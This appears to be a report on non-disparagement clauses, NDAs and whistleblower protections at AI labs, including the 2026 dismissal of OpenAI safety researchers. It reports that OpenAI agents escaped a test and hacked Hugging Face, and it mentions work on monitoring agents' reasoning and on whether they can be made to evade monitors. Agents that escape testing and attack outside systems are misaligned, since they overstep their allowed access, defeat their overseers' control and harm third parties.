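Less than six weeks after the memo, OpenAI was separately accused of using contracts that obstructed reports to the government. On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed. The Washington Post made the letter public on 13 July.

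KKC, the whistleblowers' law firm, summarised their allegations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI required employees to keep quiet about agreements that themselves broke the law, and made them waive the payments Congress created for whistleblowers. Someone who signs such a waiver may still be free to report, but would take the same risk for no reward. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding reports to the agency.

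The allegation about consent appears to conflict with the general release that Vox published, which let signers give information to state and federal agencies. Both may be accurate, since the whistleblowers also objected to employment and severance agreements, and OpenAI used more than one version of its exit papers. KKC represents one side and has kept the complaint confidential, so outsiders can't compare the wording.

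The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA and to fine the company for each improper one. They also wanted OpenAI to tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the agency.

On 19 and 29 July, Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records. Grassley (2024) then sent Sam Altman three questions, with a deadline of 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, requesting copies of the new agreements, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since then to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. The answer to this last question would have directly tested the allegation that staff needed the company's consent. Even a few requests would suggest that staff believed they needed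 permission. A count of zero would be ambiguous, because employees might have known they were free to report, or been too afraid to ask.

The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so outsiders may never learn whether it opened one here. A lack of public action by the SEC would not show that OpenAI did nothing wrong.

### Status of each restriction

| Restriction | Before May 2024 | After the 2024 changes | Late 2026 |
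|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of vested equity for refusing to sign or for criticism | Threatened in the exit papers | OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units | Units are now shares; their cancellation terms are unclear |
| One-sided non-disparagement | Lifelong for signers | OpenAI released most signers and said it would drop the clause from standard papers | Current papers unclear; staff dismissed in October 2026 criticised OpenAI publicly, but may not have signed anything |
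| Mutual non-disparagement | Binding on both sides | Still in force | Unclear, and signers may be unable to say |
| Secrecy about the agreement | Permanent | Depended on the wording of the email; HR lifted it for at least one person who asked | Unclear |
| Non-solicitation | In the general release | OpenAI released signers or said it would not enforce it | Unclear for new leavers |
| Confidentiality about OpenAI's work | In force | Unchanged | In force; OpenAI cited its information policies when it dismissed three people in October |
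| Unvested equity | Lost on leaving | Unchanged | Lost on leaving, though new staff no longer wait for a vesting cliff |
| Access to tender offers | Lower limits for former staff; exclusion threatened for those who refused to sign | Equal limits, with current staff first in a crowded sale | Former staff took part in the August buy-back; its limits are unclear |
| Forced buy-out at fair market value | Allowed at any time | OpenAI promised not to enforce it | Unclear for the new shares |
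| Limits on reports to regulators | Alleged by whistleblowers; the published release allowed reports | Subject of the SEC complaint and Grassley's questions | Outcome unclear |

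## Non-disparagement clauses at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs

Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, asked some of its British staff to agree to a non-disparagement clause when they joined, whereas OpenAI asked people to do so when they left. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of a Washington Post investigation, reports that the contract the newspaper read banned criticism of Google even after the employee left and set no end date. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reports that many of the lab's staff accepted the clause as a condition of employment.

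Someone leaving OpenAI could refuse to sign a non-disparagement agreement, as Kokotajlo did. A DeepMind engineer whose contract already contained a non-disparagement clause could not refuse it when she resigned, and she would breach that contract by criticising Google afterwards.

### How the DeepMind clause became public

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using machine learning to route electricity through power grids, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026) reports that her last day was 20 October 2026 and that she published her resignation letter on her own website. The next day, the BBC carried an interview in which she criticised Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. Her contract forbade her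 to speak, according to Giles's *Me avergüenza trabajar en una empresa que impulsa la IA*, the Spanish version of the BBC's report, and she described the ban as lasting "for the duration of my life".

Liguori had already openly opposed these contracts while she worked there. HR NEWS reports that she helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026. In April, the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, she stopped working and used sick leave and holiday to cover the time. Her employer almost certainly knew her views by October, so she probably had less to fear from stating them again than a colleague who had never objected.

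Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over the same military work, posted the clause on X on the day of Liguori's interview. He had signed it in 2024 as part of a confidentiality agreement. According to IBTimes UK, he complained that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, although UK law voids such a term to the extent that it bars them.

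Kirsch says he first raised the clause with Google in September, through a formal protected disclosure, and that nothing changed. Google tells critics that staff can safely raise concerns through dedicated channels, and his experience is direct evidence of how well those channels work, though it is only one person's account. Google later said it had "recently" changed its terms for new hires but gave no date, so it may already have been redrafting them when he complained. Outsiders can't tell whether his disclosure, the publicity or neither prompted the change.

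The text Kirsch posted is better evidence than Liguori's description because readers can examine the wording, but it shows what one person signed in one year. The Post also read a contract, and some current staff in Britain found the same clause in their own. No one has published a count of how many people the clause covers. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the London workforce at 1,200, which is a rough upper limit for that office. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes the ban as applying to the lab's staff in general, but the documented cases are all British.

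### How much silence the clause explains

Kirsch wrote in a post that staff were afraid to discuss AI safety and warfare because their contracts prohibited public criticism (quoted in Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). Yet some of his colleagues looked at their contracts only after Liguori's interview, and any who had not remembered the clause can't have been keeping quiet because of it.

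Liguori describes a broader fear in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, where she says that people worry about retaliation and their careers, and adds, "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak." Someone could feel this way without a non-disparagement clause, since an employee who embarrasses her company may lose a promotion or a future employer's goodwill. Google says it has strict policies against retaliation.

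The clause therefore probably explains less of the silence before 21 October than its wording suggests. It could have a larger effect now, because hundreds of people learned from the publicity about a restriction they may have forgotten. That is a reason for Google to deal with the old contracts as well as the new ones.

### The staff protest and Google's reply

The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. Dozens of employees had joined a discussion of the clause on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised it directly and others posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state. The protest was noticeable in an office of 1,200, but the views of most staff are unknown.

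The two current employees who spoke to the Post wanted to be able to tell the public about AI's possible harms. One doubted that Google could enforce the clause and thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause may have that effect, but this doesn't establish that Google intended it. Companies reuse contract templates for years, and whoever added the sentence may have given little thought to AI researchers. Spider's Web cautions that an employee who criticises her company can misjudge a risk, lack the business context or dislike a lawful decision. That is a good reason to check what staff say, but nobody can check claims that staff are prevented from making.

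Google responded on 30 October, nine days after Liguori's interview, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had updated its terms for new hires, "which included removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses".

Under the second statement, new hires still promise not to criticise Google while they work there, but may do so after they leave. Existing contracts stay as they are, and Google did not say whether it would amend them. The A.V. Club wrote that the company had begun removing "the NDA" from new contracts, but Google's statement concerned only non-disparagement, which is a separate restriction.

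### A promise not to enforce and an amended contract

Staff on the old terms want Google to change their contracts too. Like them, Spider's Web distinguishes between an employer's assurance about a clause and the removal of that clause from a signed agreement.

Suppose an engineer signed the clause in 2024, leaves Google in 2027 and wants to publish an article in 2029 arguing that Google tests its models badly. If she and Google have signed an amendment deleting the ban on criticism after employment, she is no longer bound by it. A later chief executive can't restore the ban without her agreement. She can show the amendment to an editor, or to a future employer who asks whether she is free to comment on Google.

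Without an amendment, her contract still forbids the article, and she must rely on what an executive told staff in 2026. That message was internal, so she may have lost access to it on her last day. If Google decided to enforce the contract anyway, she would have to show what the executive had promised, that the executive had authority to bind the company, and that the promise covered an article written three years later. A court might well protect her if she had relied on the assurance. But she would have to pay a lawyer to defend her, and a cautious editor might reject the article before any lawsuit.

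The promise still has some value. It took effect at once, whereas Google would need each employee's agreement to amend a contract. Google has also repeated it to the press, so suing a former employee now would cause a scandal. The assurance may be enough for someone planning one mild remark next month, but it is much weaker for someone deciding whether to spend years as a public critic.

OpenAI faced the same choice in 2024, when it told some former staff that it was releasing them from their agreements and others that it did not intend to enforce them. Google's message resembles the second, weaker wording. Google seems to have little to lose by releasing former staff in writing if it never intends to use the clauses against them. It may want to keep the option, or its lawyers may not have got round to the old contracts, and its public statements are consistent with either explanation.

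The promise also covers only people who leave. A current employee who criticises Google in public still breaks a term that the company has not said it will ignore, which may be one reason the Post's two sources withheld their names.

A union could eventually change this. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that DeepMind's London staff would soon vote on whether a union should negotiate for all 1,200 of them. The union would need only a majority of those voting, though organisers hoped more than half the office would vote. Two supporters, speaking anonymously, told her they had drawn on a Serbian student movement that deliberately had no leader or public face.

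The organisers' best-known demands concern the lab's work. According to Paul, they want the lab to restore a dropped pledge not to build AI weapons, create an independent ethics body and give individuals the right to refuse projects. A recognised union could also raise the old contracts, so that no single employee would have to come forward as wanting to criticise Google.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

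Anthropic's clauses became public on LessWrong in the summer of 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's memo. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees for promises like those OpenAI had sought. He said he was confident of this because of private information he could not share. He also said the company had offered at least one person a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or reveal the agreement.

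Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a reply to the discussion that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but denied that it had ever tied them to vested equity. He wrote that Anthropic had come to see even this limited use as conflicting with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

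If McCandlish's account is complete, refusing to sign cost a departing employee much less at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because she would give up severance but keep the equity she had already earned. Companies often offer severance after a dismissal or redundancy, and many people who resign are not offered any, so they would have had nothing to sign. A former employee who had left in 2023 wrote in the same discussion that he had no such agreement and had never been offered one. The terms in contracts outside the United States were closer to DeepMind's, since employees accepted them with the job.

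McCandlish said that people who had already signed could say so publicly, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic and later joined Google DeepMind, asked whether this meant Anthropic would still enforce the promise on other subjects. He later added that Anthropic had released him from his entire agreement, but that its position on other signers remained unclear. Under the offer, a signer may not know in advance whether the company will accept her complaint as a safety concern. Liguori told the broadcaster Democracy Now! that she was worried about "a specific human choice" to put AI into military systems, rather than about AI slipping out of control. An exception for safety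 might not protect someone making a similar argument about Anthropic, even though the public has an interest in hearing it.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a version of McCandlish's assurance to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic said that no non-disparagement clause it offered would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. This is firmer than a forum comment because it covers future agreements and outsiders can notice if Anthropic removes it. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy without asking the people who signed the earlier agreements.

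McCandlish did not publish a contract or say how many people had signed one. His admission confirms that the clauses existed, but most of what outsiders know about their scope comes from Anthropic.

### Meta's enforcement against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Companies rarely sue former employees for criticizing them, partly because a lawsuit would draw attention to the criticism. Meta took similar action in 2025 against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, but the dispute was not about its AI research.

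Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company dismissed her in 2017. She signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused senior executives of misconduct and of courting the Chinese government. Meta called the book false and defamatory and brought an emergency claim in arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator rather than a court decides a dispute.

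The arbitrator ruled for Meta on 12 March, the day after the book came out in the United States. He found that the company would probably show that Wynn-Williams had broken the agreement. Until the case ended, she had to stop promoting the book, avoid further disparaging remarks and do what she could to prevent further publication. The order was based on her contract and did not decide whether the book was accurate.

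It did not bind her publisher, Macmillan, which continued to sell *Careless People*. The book became a bestseller, probably helped by the attempt to restrict it. Readers could study her allegations, but the contract now barred her from answering journalists' questions about them or responding in public when Meta disputed her account.

Her agreement also reportedly set damages at $50,000 for each material breach, so ten interviews could in principle have cost her $500,000. Meta said in September 2025 that she had not had to pay anything so far.

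Wynn-Williams's case weakens the argument that a lab would never enforce a non-disparagement clause because doing so would look bad. Meta enforced hers almost eight years after she left, despite the publicity. A lab might still not pursue a researcher over a blog post, because a company has far more reason to fight a book about named executives, like hers, than a general complaint about its safety culture. But an engineer who signed a lifelong clause at 27 can't know what she will want to publish at 35, or who will be running the company by then.

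### xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese labs

The reporting on these disputes includes no comparable contract, leaked policy or signer's account from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Their former staff may be free to criticise them, or may have signed non-disparagement agreements that nobody has revealed.

In 2022, Microsoft announced that its US settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed was illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation or a wage violation. The change was to confidentiality terms and concerned mistreatment at work, so a former Microsoft engineer could not infer from it that she was free to criticise how the company tests its AI models.

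The table compares what companies and former staff have made public.

| Company | Who signed, and when | Duration | Cost of refusing | What the company has since said or done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Departing staff; the company dates the equity threat to 2019 | Lifelong | Threatened loss of vested equity | Released most signers in 2024, but not people with mutual clauses |
| Google DeepMind | Some British staff, many as a condition of employment; the text Kirsch posted dates from 2024 | No end date | The job, where the clause was a condition of employment | Says it will not enforce the clause against leavers; dropped the post-employment ban for new hires only |
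| Anthropic | People who accepted severance, and some staff outside the US | Not public | Severance pay, or possibly the job | Began removing the terms in June 2024; promised not to enforce them against safety concerns; released at least one person fully |
| Meta | Wynn-Williams, after her dismissal in 2017 | Still in force in 2025 | Severance; amount not public | Enforced the clause through arbitration |
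| Microsoft | No non-disparagement terms found | Unknown | Unknown | Narrowed some confidentiality terms in the US in 2022 |
| xAI and Chinese labs | No evidence found | Unknown | Unknown | No statement found |

### Why the list is incomplete

None of the four companies with a known non-disparagement clause disclosed it on its own initiative. Former employees leaked OpenAI's papers to Vox. Liguori broke her promise to Google, and Kirsch published the wording. McCandlish discussed Anthropic's terms only after Habryka, who had learned of them privately, raised them. Meta's clause became widely known because Wynn-Williams published a book and Meta took her to arbitration over it.

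A non-disparagement clause that everyone obeys leaves no public trace, especially if it also bans signers from mentioning it. Suppose each signer independently has a 1% chance of revealing the clause in a given year. With 500 signers, the chance that it stays secret for the year is under 1%. With 20 signers, it is about 82%. The real odds depend on how angry signers are and how much they stand to lose, but a small lab can hide a clause for longer than a large one. A company can also hide a clause for longer if it uses it only in a few negotiated exits, which often involve its most senior people.

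Whether these clauses become public also depends on reporters. The clauses at OpenAI and Google were exposed mainly by Vox, the BBC, The Intercept and The Washington Post, all of them American or British. An engineer in Hangzhou with a similar contract might have no comparable news outlet to contact.

Even when a critic is well known, the terms of their contract may not be. René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for Android platform security, resigned in June 2026 and attacked the company's management in a farewell letter to colleagues. The passages Paul quotes concern energy use and military contracts and don't indicate what Mayrhofer had signed, so he may have had no non-disparagement clause or may have ignored one.

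The number of harsh clauses outsiders know about is therefore a poor basis for ranking the labs. OpenAI's terms look worse than the others' partly because they threatened money people had already earned, and partly because Vox obtained hundreds of pages of the company's documents. If another lab had equally severe terms but its signers complied more fully, the table would list those terms as unknown.

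## Confidentiality rules for current staff, directors and outside evaluators

Unlike a non-disparagement clause, a confidentiality rule lets people give their opinion of a company, but it can keep them from sharing the facts and dates others would need to check that opinion. In 2026, some of OpenAI's safety researchers were blunt in public. Tomek Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The newsletter thezvi collected both remarks. Few companies would tolerate them, but neither describes anything that happened inside OpenAI, so a reader can't tell whether Korbak had good grounds to be unhappy.

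In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This claim is specific enough that OpenAI could confirm or rebut it from its own records. Members of Congress who later cited the report compared it with a letter OpenAI sent Congress in August and noticed that the letter left out the warnings.

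NDAs typically cover exchanges like that one, which tend to reach the public through leaks. A company that finds a leak looks for the person responsible.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times carried under the title *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

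All three had worked on keeping AI systems' reasoning visible. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, with Wang among the co-authors, that urged labs to keep this reasoning readable. In summer 2026, staff at several companies began discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

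OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face hack, and METR brought in Greenblatt to help. Korbak had reason to be in touch with Greenblatt because he was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. They exchanged messages on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to auto-delete. Balesni says they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies.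 A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date.

Each reported a different explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work and says she asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and she says she reported this immediately and told nobody its contents.

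The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October. They denied being the source for The Information and said they had acted "within the working norms of the time", as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, and to state clearly how staff may work with such groups.

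OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to KJZZ, the company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

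### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI had a real secret to protect, because the design of a leading model is very valuable to competitors. Other labs guard their designs too. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October 2026, it told its own employees to share information with them but excluded "model architectures" because of the risk of leaks. An employer also cannot check what an employee told an outsider in self-deleting messages on an unapproved app. The three had already criticised the pace or safety of AI development publicly without losing their jobs, and Korbak had openly complained about OpenAI. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired them for their opinions alone.

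In the researchers' defense, their work required contact with outsiders, and they say senior people knew about it. OpenAI gave them no written reasons. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley, and someone worried about spies or thieves would have good reason to use them. OpenAI also removed three of the employees who had pushed hardest for outside scrutiny on the same afternoon.

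Both sides could be partly right. A company can discover a breach of its rules and punish it more severely because the people involved have been inconvenient. To test for that, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal to talk to people outside the company.

Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI has not identified the information it believes the three mishandled or explained the breach that went beyond their letter. The researchers have not released the authorisation Balesni describes or their messages with Greenblatt, some of which have presumably been deleted automatically.

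OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former staff. The researchers could prove that a document they shared was harmless only by showing it to the public, which would be a second breach if OpenAI considers the document confidential. Balesni invited the company to send the researchers its specific concerns in writing, which would have let them reply without disclosing anything more widely. OpenAI said a back-and-forth would not be productive.

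The case resembles that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. He also claimed that OpenAI used the leak as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to its board. By his account, though, the company told him exactly what he was fired for, so outsiders could at least argue about a particular document. thezvi suggests that this made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, the company learned that a vague reason is easier to defend than a specific one. Both cases are public because the people dismissed chose to contest them. Someone who had leaked a secret, or who needed a reference, would be more likely to leave quietly.

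### What happened after the dismissals

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not do so in the following weeks. On 22 October, according to its list of publications, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and one of Redwood's tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR and three other organisations access to experimental models, training data and source code (Inc. Russia (2026)). OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

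Wang raised a different concern, that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Giving auditors more access would not fix this, because they rely on staff to tell them which records to request. Korbak said former colleagues had told the three of them that they were now afraid to talk to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, but he is also one of the few people frightened colleagues might tell. Current staff had not commented publicly when thezvi wrote about the case. They might have been scared, but they might also have agreed with the company or known no more about the facts than anyone else.

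On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Full answers would supply most of the missing information, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel OpenAI to give them. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but whether they were whistleblowers is part of the dispute.

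### What OpenAI's former directors could say

Directors often know more than employees about a company's largest decisions. They owe the company a duty of confidentiality because of their position, so even a director who signs nothing when leaving cannot freely publish what the board discussed.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. He returned within days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. For months, neither publicly gave an example of what they meant. In March 2024, they said in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", without describing a specific incident.

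Toner was more specific in a podcast interview that May. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. Journalists could look into both claims. She also said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. This claim mattered most for judging OpenAI's safety, but she named no process and gave no date. She said two executives had given the board screenshots and other documents, which she did not publish. Her duty of confidentiality may explain these omissions, but so could fear of a lawsuit or a wish to protect the executives.

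OpenAI's board had meanwhile hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. The lawyers held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary but not the full findings. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their authority after a breakdown of trust, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". After Toner gave her interview, Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, replied that the review had found the decision to remove Altman was not based on concerns about product safety or security.

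Taylor may have described the findings accurately, but he could choose which to cite, while Toner could not safely publish the evidence she had seen as a director. Listeners could not check either account against the full findings. Even a current director who has no quarrel with the company may leave questions unanswered, as Kolter did until he testified in court.

### What outside evaluators agree to

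METR accepts conditions in exchange for access to unreleased models and internal records. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under what METR (2026) described as a standard NDA. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR said the two organisations had an informal understanding that this review was only to protect confidential information, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But it warned that OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

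In an earlier case, such a review removed some of the public evidence for METR's conclusions about OpenAI. METR had advised the company on safety experiments for a family of models called gpt-oss, and recommended clearer criteria for its risk thresholds. METR's account of how OpenAI followed up originally compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats unpublished drafts as confidential (METR (2025)). METR did so without changing its conclusions. The comparison might even have reflected well on OpenAI, by showing what the company had improved after receiving advice.

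Outside evaluators do not always tell readers that information has been removed. Several companies gave METR information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on the condition that they could redact anything non-public or withdraw at any time. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that several interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but an evaluator that wants them to take part again has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

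#### The Hugging Face investigation

Two METR employees and Greenblatt disclosed more about their terms when they reported on the hack in August 2026. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI agreed at the outset to let them describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators negotiated wording to mark the redactions, and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had marked.

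Under this arrangement, readers know that a restriction exists and roughly what it covers, which the secrecy clause in OpenAI's old exit papers kept from them. For example, one marked redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model in the attack, so readers can see that part of the explanation for the agents' behavior may be missing.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. They spent six days on its premises, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, which suggests it wasn't trying to keep them ignorant. After OpenAI gave feedback, the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such changes are common when the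 subject of a report reviews a draft, and some probably made it more accurate, but readers can't compare the versions.

The agreed scope probably limited the report more than the redactions did. It covered seven questions about the incident, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test's design contributed to the agents' behaviour. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the main model themselves. METR had written in July that a thorough investigation would require this access and some ability to search the training data (The Decoder summarised its list).

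These exclusions became important on 16 November, when California's attorney general sued OpenAI for allegedly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) paraphrases a company spokesman as responding that OpenAI had, among other steps, "commissioned and published a separate independent report". The independent report is good evidence about what the agents did, and OpenAI deserves credit for allowing it, but it cannot show whether the safeguards were adequate because the investigators had agreed not to examine them.

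#### Review of a company's own redactions

Anthropic used another method when it gave METR the full text of a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. METR assessed the report's argument and the parts Anthropic planned to withhold from the public (METR (2026)). Readers still cannot see the withheld passages, but they have the opinion of an outside evaluator who has seen them. That opinion is most useful when the evaluator is free to say that a redaction hides something important.

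Evaluators also have their own confidentiality rules. METR sorts its information into six levels of sensitivity, and its confidentiality policy covers its relationships with labs as well as the labs' secrets (METR, 2026). When METR declined to comment to NPR on the October dismissals, it may have been honouring an agreement with OpenAI, following its own policy or staying out of a dispute between a partner and its former staff.

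Some outside evaluations reach readers only through the lab's own reports. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers, and said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what meets that standard. If a system card contains no alarming result from an outside tester, the tester may have found nothing alarming, or OpenAI may have left the result out.

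### Published policies on raising concerns

After the scandal over its exit paperwork, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. As of mid-2025, no other large lab had published such a policy in full, and it is unclear how many have done so since. The policy describes internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, and tells staff that they may report to government agencies. Neither route permits staff to give confidential information to a journalist or post it online.

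Other labs have made narrower statements. For example, Google has given an assurance about dedicated channels, and Anthropic has made a promise about safety concerns that covers its non-disparagement clauses but not its NDAs.

The October dismissals exposed a gap in the rules between internal reporting and going public. The three researchers were talking to outside specialists, partly for their jobs, and they defended themselves by appealing to working norms because they believed the rules had become unclear. Anthropic partly fills this gap for METR by instructing staff to share information with it and listing what to leave out. With such a list, an employee can tell in advance whether a conversation is allowed, and if the company fires her for it anyway, outsiders can compare what she did with the rule.

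## Which restrictions the law voids and which it leaves standing

An employee can sign away much of her freedom to talk about her employer, but some of those promises are legally unenforceable, and companies occasionally face penalties for asking for them. The outcome depends on what she reveals, whom she tells and where she works.

Imagine an engineer who tests models at a lab and has signed an NDA and a lifelong non-disparagement clause. She is considering four disclosures:

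- telling a regulator that executives lied to investors about the theft of a model, which she suspects was fraud
- telling a regulator that the next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, although releasing it would break no law
- telling a newspaper about the same danger
- posting that the chief executive is careless and should be replaced

The table gives a simplified answer to whether her contract can forbid each one.

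| Disclosure | California | US federal law | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, to a regulator | No | No | No | No, if the fraud breaches EU rules that the whistleblower directive covers |
| Weapon risk, to a regulator | No, if managing such risks is part of her job; otherwise usually yes | Usually yes | No, if she reasonably believes it is likely to endanger people | Yes, unless the risk also involves a breach of EU law |
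| Weapon risk, to a newspaper | Yes | Yes | No, if she meets extra conditions | Yes, unless there is a breach and she meets extra conditions |
| Criticism of the chief executive | Mostly yes | Yes for managers; only partly for other staff | Yes | Yes, subject to national law |

### Reporting a suspected crime

Reports of securities fraud are the easiest case. In the United States, SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits hindering anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, expressly including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

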